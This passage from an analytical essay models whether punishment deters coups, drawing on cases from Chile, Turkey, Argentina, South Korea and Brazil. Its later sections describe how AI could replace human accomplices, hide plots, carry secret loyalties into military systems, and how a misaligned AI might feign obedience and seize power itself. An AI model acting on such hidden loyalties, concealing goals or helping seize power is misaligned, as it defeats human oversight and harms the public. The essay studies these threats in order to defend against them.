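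Chile's Supreme Court treated Decree Law 2191 of 1978 as a valid amnesty law. It described amnesty in general as a political act by a legislature, which accepts the lesser evil of forgetting some crimes to avoid a greater one. But in 1978 the legislature was the junta. Amnesty International's *Informe en derecho sobre la incompatibilidad del Decreto Ley Nº 2191* (2001) reports that UN treaty bodies and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights consider the decree incompatible with Chile's duty to investigate.

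Chilean judges eventually found a way around the amnesty, which covered crimes committed before March 1978. They reasoned that if agents had abducted someone and nobody had found the body, the kidnapping was still going on, so the amnesty did not apply. Courts have since convicted dozens of military personnel. Pinochet died in 2006 without a conviction.

After their coup in September 1980, Turkey's generals wrote their own immunity into a new constitution. In 1982, 91 percent of voters approved it in a referendum that also made the coup's leader, General Kenan Evren, president. Its provisional Article 15 barred any criminal, financial or legal claim against the ruling council over its decisions and shielded the council's laws from constitutional review. Parliament lifted the protection for laws in 2001, but the generals kept their personal immunity until another referendum on 12 September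 2010, thirty years after the coup.

Argentina's junta issued an amnesty in September 1983, weeks before an election, and the new Congress annulled it in December. The generals had lost the Falklands War to Britain the year before and had little bargaining power left. By contrast, Evren stayed on as president until 1989, and Pinochet commanded Chile's army until 1998, eight years after he gave up the presidency. Judging from this small sample, an amnesty lasts about as long as its beneficiaries keep some power.

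In Thailand, immunity for coups has become routine. Haberkorn's *Dictatorship on Trial* counts thirteen successful coups there since 1932 and describes how amnesty laws and court decisions have blocked justice for them. A Thai general planning another coup would have good reason to set r close to zero.

### Trials that came late

The main evidence against step 2 is that some successful coup leaders did eventually face judges. These are the best-known cases.

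| Leader | From seizure to first verdict | Sentence | Time served | What ended their rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jorge Videla, Argentina | 1976 to 1985, almost 10 years | Life | About 5 years after the verdict, then a pardon; later imprisoned again | End of his term in 1981, when another general succeeded him; military rule itself collapsed after the Falklands War of 1982 |
| Chun Doo-hwan, South Korea | 1979 to 1996, almost 17 years | Death, cut to life on appeal | About 2 years, then a pardon | End of his term in 1988, after mass protests had forced a free election |
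| Roh Tae-woo, South Korea | 1979 to 1996, almost 17 years | 22½ years, cut to 17 | About 2 years, then a pardon | End of his elected term in 1993 |
| Kenan Evren, Turkey | 1980 to 2014, almost 34 years | Life | None; died during his appeal | End of his term in 1989 |
| Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan | 1999 to 2019, 20 years (12 from his second seizure in 2007) | Death, in his absence | None | Resignation in 2008, under threat of impeachment |

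Argentina acted fastest and, in the long run, punished most heavily. In 1985 a civilian court tried nine members of the juntas for murder, torture and unlawful detention, and convicted five. So a junta that had seized power without killing anyone might have escaped trial. Parliament then passed two laws that blocked most further prosecutions, and in 1990 President Carlos Menem pardoned the convicted commanders. Courts struck down those laws and pardons in the 2000s. Jorge Videla, one of the five, received new sentences and died in prison in 2013 at 87.

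South Korea punished the coup itself. In July 1995 prosecutors declined to charge Chun and Roh, on the theory that nobody can punish a successful coup, which is roughly the rule in *Dosso*. Public anger grew that autumn when investigators uncovered Roh's secret political funds. In December the National Assembly passed a special law that excluded the two men's time in office from the limitation period. The courts then convicted both of mutiny, treason and bribery. President Kim Young-sam pardoned them in December 1997.

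That special law addresses a problem with any late trial. If the deadline for prosecution keeps running while the offender controls the prosecutors, the offender becomes immune by staying in power until it passes, even without an amnesty.

A Turkish court sentenced Evren to life in prison in June 2014, when he was 96 and in hospital. He died the following May, before the judgment became final. The prospect of being sentenced at 96 could hardly have worried him in 1980, when he was 63.

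Musharraf was tried for his second seizure of power. In November 2007, already president, he suspended the constitution and removed dozens of judges who would not take yet another oath. Judges had upheld his 1999 coup and parliament had endorsed it, but no parliament endorsed the 2007 emergency. According to *Musharraf on Trial*, an essay on Pakistan's law of treason, the court reasoned that the 2007 coup justified a treason charge because it violated judicial independence, which the court considered inviolable. Musharraf had left for Dubai long before the court sentenced him to death. A higher court annulled the verdict within weeks, and the Supreme Court restored the death sentence in January 2024, eleven months after he died.

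All five men had lost power before anyone prosecuted them. The delays also weaken the threat of punishment. If a plotter discounts the future by 5 percent a year, a penalty loses about 38 percent of its weight over Argentina's delay and about 80 percent over Turkey's. In the model, d would be roughly 0.62 for Argentina and 0.19 for Turkey.

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. Zhu's data include 245 coups that removed a leader between 1950 and 2024. If 40 of them eventually led to the trial of the person who took over, which is a generous assumption, r would be about 0.16. With d at 0.5, the prospect of trial would then lower the value of the plot in the model that has a 0.9 chance of success from 74 to about 60. To deter that plotter, r would have to reach 0.82. The calculation also overstates the deterrent, because it assumes that a convicted leader suffers the maximum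 penalty, and Chun served two years.

### Penalties from abroad

The usurper does not control foreign courts, so in principle they avoid the problem in step 2. In October 1998 British police arrested Pinochet in London on a warrant from a Spanish judge. He spent about a year and a half under house arrest before the British government let him go home on health grounds.

Pinochet's arrest frightened former dictators, but it is a limited deterrent to coups. The charges concerned torture and other abuses rather than the coup itself, and the arrest came seven months after he had given up command of the army. International law generally shields a sitting head of state from foreign criminal courts, so prosecution abroad usually has to wait until the ruler loses power.

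The International Criminal Court can charge sitting heads of state, but only with genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or aggression against another state. Overthrowing one's own government is not one of these crimes, so the court could not prosecute someone who took over a country without mass violence. A usurper can also withdraw the country from the court, although withdrawal takes a year and does not cancel liability for earlier crimes. The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving.

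Sanctions and suspensions can take effect while the usurper still rules. Lansberg (2020) quotes a clause from a 1993 US appropriations act on aid to countries whose government "is deposed by military coup or decree". But someone has to decide that a coup has happened, and after Egypt's army removed the president in 2013, the US government chose not to determine whether one had. The African Union suspends members after unconstitutional changes of government, and its charter on democracy bars coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore civilian rule.

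In the model, penalties like these reduce W, the value of holding power, but not the chance of success. For the plotter with a 0.9 chance of success, the expected penalty for failure is 16, so the plot is worthwhile if W is more than about 18. W started at 100, so foreign governments would have to destroy more than four fifths of it to deter that person. Zhu argues that coup attempts depend mainly on the expected chance of success. If so, a penalty that applies only to successful rulers reduces the less important factor, though it might still deter a plotter whose chances were closer to even.

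It is hard to measure whether foreign penalties have prevented coups. Coups peaked during the Cold War, with twelve in 1964 alone by Lansberg's count, and became rarer afterwards. The African ban on unconstitutional changes of government was adopted in 2000, after the Cold War had ended and as more African countries were holding elections. Simply comparing the years before and after the ban would attribute the effects of both changes to the ban.

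The African Union has penalized coups inconsistently since 2020. Soldiers took power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Guinea and Sudan in 2021, twice in Burkina Faso in 2022, and in Niger and Gabon in 2023. The Union suspended all six countries, but not Chad, where a military council installed the late president's son in 2021. Its democracy charter bars coup leaders from standing in elections held to restore democratic order. Gabon's coup leader stood for president in April 2025 anyway and won, and the Union lifted the country's suspension within weeks.

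West Africa's regional bloc tried harsher measures in January 2022, when it closed borders with Mali and froze the state's assets after the junta proposed to delay elections for years. It lifted the sanctions that July, after the junta promised a vote by early 2024, but the vote did not take place. Such measures may have deterred some plotters elsewhere, since coups that never happen don't appear in the data. But the penalties did not stop a second group of officers in Mali or Burkina Faso, who had just seen their predecessors penalized.

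Self-coups attract even less punishment. Pousadela (2026), in *The Legal Path to Autocracy*, an opinion article on African presidents who extend their own rule, points out that a military takeover can get a country suspended, while presidents who rewrite the rules have so far faced no penalty. Her main example is Zimbabwe, where President Emmerson Mnangagwa signed an amendment in July 2026 that lengthened his term from five to seven years and postponed the next election to 2030. The African Union's charter counts constitutional changes that infringe the principles of democratic change of government as violations, but the will to apply that rule to a sitting president is missing.

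### How long the protection lasts

Several historical facts count against the premise as first stated. Judges usually remain in office, immunity sometimes collapses, and a few usurpers have died in prison or under sentence. A usurper may also be punished outside the law. Junior officers who took over Ghana in June 1979 shot three former military heads of state within weeks. A plotter might reasonably fear the next coup more than any court, and that fear would deter even someone who expected to control every judge.

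But each of these penalties came after the ruler had lost power, so the outcome depends a lot on how soon that happens. In Cyprus, the plotters of the July 1974 coup installed Nikos Sampson as president, and he lasted eight days. By 1975 the island's Supreme Court had ruled that his regime had no legal basis, and in 1976 another court sentenced him to twenty years in prison. Evren's immunity, in contrast, outlasted his presidency by two decades.

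Zhu finds that leaders who take power in a coup are removed sooner than leaders who overstay their lawful term, a narrower category than the self-coup. Attempts to overstay have also succeeded more often, in 87 of 110 cases (79 percent) since 1945, compared with about half of coups. Leaders who try to overstay and fail generally suffer less than failed coup plotters. So punishment after the fact is weakest against people who already hold office, who are also best placed to rewrite the law on their own terms.

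Step 2 therefore holds while the usurper rules but becomes doubtful afterwards, so a plotter who expects to rule until death has almost no reason to fear a trial.

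## How advanced AI weakens the threat of punishment

Pinochet, Evren and Musharraf each took power with the army's backing, and for years afterward the law could do little to them. But each takeover depended on thousands of soldiers and officials who could have refused to take part, warned the government or been deterred by fear of standing trial themselves. Advanced AI could do the work of many of those people, which is probably the main way it would weaken the threat of punishment. It could also make a plot more likely to succeed, help hide it and prolong the rule that follows.

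### Accomplices

In the model, the leader of a plot with a 0.9 chance of success expects to gain 74, while a subordinate who values success at 10 expects to lose 7 by joining. So a penalty that can't deter the leader can still deter the people the leader needs.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) describes soldiers and civil servants as a check within the US government, because they have their own values and a duty to the Constitution, and lack many of the legal protections that a president has. AI systems built for obedience "would not fear criminal liability" and would have no reputation or conscience to worry about. O'Keefe, the research director of the Institute for Law & AI, wants Congress to approve the riskiest government uses of AI in advance.

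O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, add that a later president may prosecute subordinates who broke the law, and that the law protects the jobs of those who refuse to break it. Leaders can try to cancel the threat of prosecution by promising pardons, but a US president can't pardon a crime before it is committed. Subordinates must therefore break the law first and trust the leader to stay in office and keep the promise, whereas an AI system doesn't need such a promise.

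Accomplices can also report the plot. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who learns of it has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in time, and that they decide independently.

| People who know of the plot | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

If the law punishes the conspiracy itself with a penalty of 100, half the maximum, the leader in the model gives up once 28 people must know about the plot. If only five must know, the plot is still worth about 57 to the leader. Real accomplices don't decide independently whether to talk, because leaders recruit friends and close-knit units in which everybody may stay silent. The chance of exposure would therefore probably rise more slowly with the number of accomplices than it does in the model.

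AI can weaken deterrence even if a plot still needs some people. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) says that 20 people using Project Maven, a Defense Department program that analyses video with AI, can do work that once took 2,000. Project Maven has nothing to do with coups, but a similar cut in the number of people a plot needs would lower the chance that someone reports it from near certainty to one in three. The people still needed would also be easier to recruit if AI made the plot more likely to succeed. If the chance of success rose from 0.9 to 0.95, the subordinate's expected loss of 7 would become an expected gain of 1.5.

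Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. One reason he gave is that weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the armed forces and strongly committed to the rule of law. A company that made fully autonomous weapons would not need soldiers. Armies also buy from several suppliers, who would have to collude, but that protection would disappear if one company's AI designed all the weapons.

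Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, is more concerned with friction within the government than with the fear of prosecution. The US executive branch has nearly 3 million employees, who can delay a directive, misread it or not know what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein thinks an AI model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could check every government memo against the president's preferences. He thinks this doesn't require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task.

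Friction from officials matters most in a self-coup, because many of its steps look lawful individually. A civil servant who helps rewrite an agency's guidance commits no obvious crime and has little to fear from a later prosecutor, but can still work slowly, ask for a legal opinion or talk to a colleague. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) connects this friction to what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act as their employer wishes. In a liberal democracy, even elected leaders should meet resistance from government institutions, although the usual assumption is that agents should carry out their employer's wishes faithfully.

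The need for human accomplices is an unreliable safeguard, since in every successful coup enough soldiers obeyed or stood aside. It is much stronger in mature democracies, where, according to Forethought, soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI would therefore make the greatest difference in the countries where coups are now rarest.

### The chance of success

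Forethought expects AI to improve a plotter's chances of success mainly by giving a few people far more skilled labour than anyone else has. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or even billions of copies of a system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. These copies could put more effort into strategy, cyber operations and weapons research than the whole world does today.

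A plotter also doesn't need to control most of the armed forces. Historically, a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other units from intervening. Davidson thinks even a tenth of a military's AI systems could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In the model, increasing the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the plot's expected value from −30 to 22, so the maximum penalty for failure no longer deters the plotter.

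AI could also help plotters judge their chances of success, and uncertainty deters only those who can't investigate. Plotters have usually had to involve other people to investigate a plan, and any of those people might reveal it. Forethought suggests that a head of state could instead ask an AI adviser whether the military's systems were loyal enough to support a coup. Accurate advice might sometimes prevent an attempt, though, by showing an overconfident leader that the odds were worse than they seemed.

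AI may also increase the power that a successful seizure would bring. According to Forethought, rapid AI progress could make the leading country so powerful that whoever took control of it might effectively control the rest of the world. The threat of punishment for failure would deter someone who wanted that much power only if they were unlikely to succeed.

How soon AI could plan a takeover is uncertain. In the 2025 AXRP interview, Davidson expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or maths, where a computer can check the answer and so provide feedback for training. AI's persuasiveness had already surprised him, and he recalled an experiment in which AI comments on Reddit were about as persuasive as those of the top few percent of human commenters. The host, Daniel Filan, understood that the University of Zurich researchers would not publish the experiment because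 they had broken the forum's rule against AI posing as people. Outsiders therefore can't easily check the result.

### Discovery and proof

Many American scandals became public only because someone inside government spoke up. O'Keefe and colleagues list the My Lai massacre, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. They expect government AI systems to keep secrets by default because developers will have to build them that way, so they think officials may give AI their most controversial work. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* similarly suggests that AI weakens two checks on a government's national security work, leaks and tension between agencies.

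AI can also help a leader watch the people who remain. Rozenshtein describes how the Trump administration used Llama 2, Meta's AI model, to classify federal employees' replies to an early 2025 email offering them a choice between new working conditions and resignation. He argues that the same technology could search employees' messages for signs of dissent.

Even after a plot fails, prosecutors must show who was behind it. An AI system can act online without revealing whom it works for, so O'Keefe and colleagues think it may be hard to link, say, the hacking of a rival politician to the official responsible. If this halved the chance of catching and convicting a failed plotter, from 0.8 to 0.4, the maximum penalty would stop deterring once the plot's chance of success passed about 0.44, instead of 0.62. AI's speed might also let a government finish an unlawful action before a judge could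 order it to stop. The victims would then have to rely on remedies after the fact, which may be hard to win against the federal government.

Records make discovery more likely. Davidson points out that a company that trained a secret loyalty into a model would leave evidence in the training data and in any stored copy of the model. Someone might develop a better test five years later, run it on the old copy and find the loyalty. He thinks that for most of a period of very rapid AI progress, a company considering a secret loyalty would conclude that it might get caught. But records deter only if someone outside the plot keeps them, and O'Keefe warns that AI systems could be very thorough in covering their tracks.

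A president could argue openly that the military's AI systems should obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson sees this as an advantage that presidents have over company executives, who would need to keep the loyalty secret. Better detection would not help unless a rule forbade the arrangement, because inspectors would find only what the president had already announced.

### Length of rule

A late trial can happen only if the ruler falls, and rulers usually fall because other people stop cooperating. Mass protests forced a free election in South Korea, and the threat of impeachment drove Musharraf from office. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because of widespread opposition. He thinks powerful AI might change this, because a regime could use it to replace anyone who refused to cooperate.

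Forethought's claim that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely depends on several assumptions. AI and robots would have to do nearly all of the state's work, including that of the ruler's closest allies, who might otherwise turn against the ruler. The AI systems would also have to keep serving the ruler's goals for decades. Foreign governments would have to be unable or unwilling to intervene, which is more plausible if AI has made one country dominant.

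Davidson discusses what happens if the second assumption fails. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might only appear to obey the ruler and eventually take power itself. Filan suggested that this risk could deter plotters. A company that managed to train a secret loyalty into an AI system would know that such a system can hide its goals, and it should wonder whether the system was also hiding goals from the company. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep some tests that it had never trained the model to pass. But he agreed that companies worried about misalignment would hesitate.

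The model gives a rough idea of how much the fear of an AI takeover could deter a plotter. If the plotter sees a 5 percent chance that the AI takes over after a successful coup, and this would be as bad for the plotter as the maximum penalty, the value of the plot falls from 74 to about 60. Late trials lower it by roughly the same amount under a generous estimate. The perceived chance of a takeover would have to be about 27 percent to deter the plotter.

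A plotter needs to hold power only until death to escape punishment, which may be just 25 years for someone who takes over at 60. Trials long after a seizure of power are already so rare that ruling them out would change a plotter's calculation only a little. Indefinite rule would be a disaster for the country, but it would weaken deterrence much less than replacing accomplices with AI would.

### Reasons for doubt

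The scenario requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought described it. AI has improved quickly in the eighteen months since, so the gap at that time is a poor guide to how close the danger is now. AI systems with singular or secret loyalties are also most dangerous when armies and ministries rely heavily on AI, but governments adopt software slowly.

Rozenshtein thinks existing tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for his scenario. He and Forethought differ on the capability required mostly because they are describing different dangers. Checking memos against a president's preferences is much easier than replacing soldiers with robots. The danger Rozenshtein describes could therefore arrive first, and AI used this way would help a self-coup more than a sudden seizure by force.

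Defenders will have AI too. Forethought says a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had similar capabilities. Companies with similarly capable systems could use them to monitor one another's, and auditors could use AI to look for secret loyalties. This protection fails if one company gets far ahead, and it is weaker against singular loyalty. Davidson points out that outsiders can't install their own software on robots that the government controls, however good that software is. Filan added that anyone who resisted a president's lawful control of those robots might appear to be the one attempting a coup.

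Davidson also doubts that a company could easily control a whole military through hidden loyalties, and thinks it might be impossible. He expects armed forces to use hundreds of different AI systems that interact in complicated ways, and contractors might review the designs. Armed forces already check for foreign sabotage, and the same checks might expose a company's hidden loyalties. An army that obeys one person also puts that person at risk, because a rival who stole the means of commanding it could take over the whole force at once.

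### Government and military use in 2026

The US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch as of 13 April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. But the number of uses is weak evidence of how many people AI has replaced or what decisions it makes. Federal rules also exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing their uses individually, so the inventory has the least detail on the organisations that would matter most in a coup.

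Less is publicly known about the military. Rozenshtein reported in October 2025 that the Defense Department had awarded $800 million in AI contracts that July and had detailed procedures for developing autonomous lethal weapons. An AI-controlled F-16 had also fought human pilots in mock dogfights. The department clearly wants such systems, but these facts don't show that it has given them command of its forces.

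The terms on which the military can use AI are in dispute. The Defense Department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 26 March 2026 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction. O'Keefe says the central questions in the dispute include whether large language models should be used in lethal autonomous weapons.

In May 2026 O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that the most advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. At that point, a president who gave an unlawful order still needed people to carry it out, and a later government could prosecute them for doing so.

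## Where punishment still deters, and where it backfires

About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, according to Colpus, a dataset by the political scientists Chin, Carter and Wright. Plotters who fail must answer to the government they tried to overthrow, usually while its courts, police and prisons still work. This is the best argument for relying on punishment, because the law loses its hold on usurpers only if they win.

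### What happens to plotters who fail

The odds are probably worse than even for someone who is only starting to plan. Plotters choose their moment and drop plans that look hopeless, so the attempts on record are the more promising ones. Attempts are also rare, averaging about one per country every 25 years since 1950. A count of attempts leaves out plots that collapse before anyone acts. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, includes conspiracies in its list of 1,161 coup events and classifies a Brazilian plot of December 2022 as a conspiracy.

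Slightly over 60 percent of the conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010 went to prison or were executed, according to an estimate cited in *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil's 2022 election* (De Bruin and Sullivan, 2025). The rest got off fairly lightly. Many governments simply demote or dismiss plotters, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, an article by political scientists who study coups. Exile is also popular, because it discourages the plotter's supporters from mobilising.

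The figures so far are based on 80 percent of failed plotters suffering the maximum penalty. If only 60 percent do, a plot with even odds is worth −10 to its leader instead of −30, and punishment stops deterring once the chance of success passes about 0.55, down from 0.62. Punishment still deters a plotter with even odds, but by a small margin, and one who slightly overestimated those odds would go ahead.

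Harsher penalties may not be the reason coups are rare in democracies. Failed plotters often face the most severe punishment where courts are not independent. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, executed more than a dozen officers and civilians over an alleged plot in 1978. Yet nearly three quarters of coup attempts take place in dictatorships. Plotters there may have a better chance of succeeding, or more reason to fear what the ruler will do to them if they wait.

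Failure doesn't always end a plotter's career. Hugo Chávez went to prison for leading a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998. Jerry Rawlings failed in Ghana in May 1979 and took power the next month. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, occupied the legislature with armed soldiers in February 2020 and threatened to dissolve it. He backed down and suffered no legal or political penalty, and his party won a supermajority the following year. The model treats a failed plot as a pure loss, which overstates how much a plotter with a popular following stands to lose.

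### Two presidents who failed

A leader who attempts a self-coup in a democracy and fails usually loses office but faces no further punishment. In *How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice*, Da Ros and Gehrke (2026) count only eleven former heads of government since 1946 whom their own countries' civilian courts have convicted of a coup or self-coup, and only three of them had led plots that failed. President Jorge Serrano Elías of Guatemala, for example, tried to dissolve Congress and rule by decree in 1993, fled when the army withdrew its support, and never faced prosecution.

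Jair Bolsonaro, one of the three, was president of Brazil when he narrowly lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. According to Da Ros and Gehrke, he showed the heads of the armed forces a plan to declare a state of emergency, annul the result and replace the electoral court with a body of senior officers, who would run a new election. The plotters also planned to assassinate Lula, his vice-president and a Supreme Court justice. The navy's commander backed Bolsonaro, but the commanders of the army and air force refused. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, hoping to provoke the military into stepping in.

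On 11 September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro and seven allies and sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison. Three retired army generals and an admiral received at least 19 years each. Brazil had punished none of the more than a dozen coups and coup attempts it had seen since 1889. Da Ros and Gehrke think a conviction would have been extremely unlikely if Bolsonaro had stayed in power.

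His punishment has become less certain since then. Neves (2026), in *Decisão do STF pode reduzir prisão de Bolsonaro*, reports that he has served the sentence at home since March 2026, when Justice Alexandre de Moraes let him recover there from bronchopneumonia. Congress also passed a law that shortens sentences for coup plotters, overriding Lula's veto in April 2026, but Moraes suspended it in May. The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Sets Vote on Riot Sentence Law* (2026) explains the main change. Judges currently add together the sentences for attempting a coup and for violently abolishing the democratic order. Under the new law, they would impose only the heavier sentence, increased by between a sixth and a half.

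Neves cites an estimate that Bolsonaro could move to a lighter regime after about two years and four months under a law that cuts sentences for coup crimes. The full court is due to vote on the law online between 4 and 15 December 2026 (Silva, 2026, *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms*). An election win for his son Flávio could have freed Bolsonaro sooner. Flávio ran for president in 2026 and promised that his first act would be to end his father's house arrest (Excélsior, *Corte Suprema de Brasil evaluará en diciembre ley que reduce pena*). He lost the run-off to Lula, but the family's party will be the largest in both houses of Congress from February.

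South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol still had more than two years left in office when he declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to surround the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got through to overturn the decree within hours. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Korean law allows only death or life imprisonment for that crime, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). The special counsel has asked the appeals court for the death penalty, and The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that the court will rule on 26 January 2027. South Korea has executed nobody since 1997, so in practice the maximum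 punishment is life in prison.

Yoon's other sentences would do little to deter someone who already faces life in prison. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year term in a case that included his use of presidential guards to resist arrest, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He is also appealing a 30-year term over drone flights towards North Korea. Prosecutors say he ordered the flights to raise tensions and create a pretext for martial law, according to ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026).

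The two cases don't fit the claim that heavier and more certain penalties prevent coups. South Korea had convicted two former presidents of a coup, and Yoon faced at least life in prison under the law, but he went ahead. Brazilian officers had never seen a court punish a coup, yet two of the three commanders refused to join one. The two may have refused on principle, or because they expected the plan to fail.

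Yoon may also have discounted the threat because Chun and Roh had won early pardons. He still maintains that declaring martial law is not in itself an insurrection, and a president who believes the constitution permits an act won't weigh the penalty for it, however severe. This makes punishment especially weak against self-coups, because a general who sends tanks to the palace can hardly think that it is legal.

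### Why accomplices are easier to deter

A leader needs other people, at least until AI can do their work, and those people have less to gain. The subordinate in the model values success at only 10, so they need much better odds than the leader before joining.

A subordinate can also stand aside until it is clear who will win, and then support the winner. This means giving up a share of the spoils but carries almost no risk. The threat of prosecution makes such hedging more attractive. Hedging alone won't stop a coup, though, because coup leaders often need other units only to stay in their barracks.

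Reporting the plot does more harm to the leader. If the subordinate values the state's reward for a timely report at 5, reporting is the better choice unless the plot's chance of success is above about 0.97. A reward worth 10 equals the most the subordinate could gain from the coup, so reporting is better at any odds. Buying off the leader of a plot with a 0.9 chance of success would take an offer worth 74. No government could pay ambitious people that much to refrain from treason, but it can afford to outbid the leader for a driver or a systems administrator.

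This assumes that reporting is safe, which is doubtful in a self-coup, when the police and prosecutors may answer to the plotter. Brazil's Supreme Court got around Bolsonaro's prosecutor-general. Starting in March 2019, it opened its own criminal investigations into attacks on the court, under an internal rule it had never used before. Da Ros and Gehrke note that supporters considered this essential to the court's independence, while critics thought it gave the justices too much power and endangered due process. But it meant potential informants could go to a body the president didn't control.

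Accomplices can also help convict a leader after a plot has failed. Bolsonaro's aide-de-camp, Lieutenant-Colonel Mauro Cid, signed a plea bargain in late 2023, and his testimony and the files on his phone and computer revealed detailed plans. The commanders of the army and air force testified that Bolsonaro had sought their support. In the model, raising the chance of convicting a failed leader from 60 to 80 percent restores deterrence against plots with a 55 to 62 percent chance of success.

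Leniency weakens deterrence, because people who expect to trade testimony for a short sentence have less to fear from joining a plot. Prosecutors can limit the problem by offering a deal only to whoever comes forward first. Each accomplice then has to worry that someone else will come forward sooner, and nobody can count on the deal when deciding whether to join.

Even a pardon already granted may not protect an accomplice. Daniel Silveira, a congressman allied with Bolsonaro, was convicted in April 2022 after posting a video attacking the justices of Brazil's Supreme Court, and Bolsonaro quickly pardoned him. The court froze Silveira's bank accounts anyway. In 2023, after Bolsonaro had left office, it ordered Silveira's arrest again and annulled the pardon. American courts would find it much harder to cancel a pardon.

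Hedgers are the hardest people to punish. Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, suggested calling the cabinet meeting that the constitution required before martial law. He said he had tried to talk Yoon out of the plan. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that the trial court sentenced him to 23 years, partly because it held that the country's second most powerful official had a duty to stop the declaration. The appeals court rejected that reasoning and cut the sentence to 15 years. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Supreme Court sent the case back in November 2026, by nine votes to three, because prosecutors had not proved that Han meant to help Yoon by calling the meeting. The court left in place other findings against him, including that he discussed cutting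 off power and water to critical media.

The trial court's approach would discourage senior officials from hedging by making it dangerous for them to do nothing, but it could also send people to prison for being present when someone else committed a crime. The Supreme Court's majority refused to relax the ordinary principles of criminal law just because the offence was serious. As a result, an official who goes along with a coup without clearly intending it can expect a lighter punishment, and a self-coup may need many such officials.

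### Damages for near misses

Courts could also punish smaller harms that reveal the danger of a larger one. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed this for AI accidents in 2024. Some harms, which he calls uninsurable, are so large that a court could not in practice make anyone pay for them. But the same AI system may first cause a harm that a court can deal with. Weil would let courts add punitive damages then, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. He would not require the proof of malice or recklessness that courts normally demand for punitive damages.

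Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million, and the developer will never pay it. The system also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer's expected payment rises by $100 million, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe.

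The proposal shares the aim of a precondition rule, since the company pays while the courts still work. In October 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff responded to proposals of this kind, arguing that liability and insurance could do only a limited amount for AI safety. They cited cybersecurity, where lawsuits and a large insurance market have not made companies reliably secure. In the example, a court would also have to estimate a 1 in 10,000 risk of something that has never happened, and a developer worth less than $10 billion could not pay.

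Proving who caused the smaller harm can be difficult too. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI systems weaken liability law because they are opaque and many companies, often in different countries, contribute to each one. Some reforms would shift the burden of proof to developers. Tran still wants more attention to what happens after harm, because rules made in advance can't anticipate everything AI systems will do in use. That is a good reason to keep liability for accidents, but a weaker reason to rely on it against a seizure of power, which a person plans and lawmakers can foresee in outline.

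For plots, the main problem is that a careful plotter may not cause any near misses. An unsafe AI system will tend to fail in small ways before it fails in a large one, because the same flaw causes both. Someone who plants a secret loyalty wants the system to behave perfectly until the seizure of power. If the chance of a revealing accident falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages in the example have to rise from $10 billion to $10 trillion, which no company could pay. The damages would also fall on the company, whose finances would matter little to an executive who expected to be running the country by then.

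Some plots do cause smaller harms along the way. A group might rehearse by hacking a rival, or an AI's badly built loyalty might become visible at the wrong time. Yoon's alleged drone flights were a harm of this kind, but prosecutors brought that case only after he had lost power. A self-coup is more likely than a secret plot to give early warning, because its leader usually needs public support. Bolsonaro spent years telling voters that the voting machines were unreliable. In October 2021 Brazil's electoral court removed one of his allies, the state legislator Fernando Francischini, for making similar claims and barred him from office for eight years. The court relied on that precedent in June 2023 when it banned Bolsonaro from running until 2030.

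### When fear of prosecution encourages a coup

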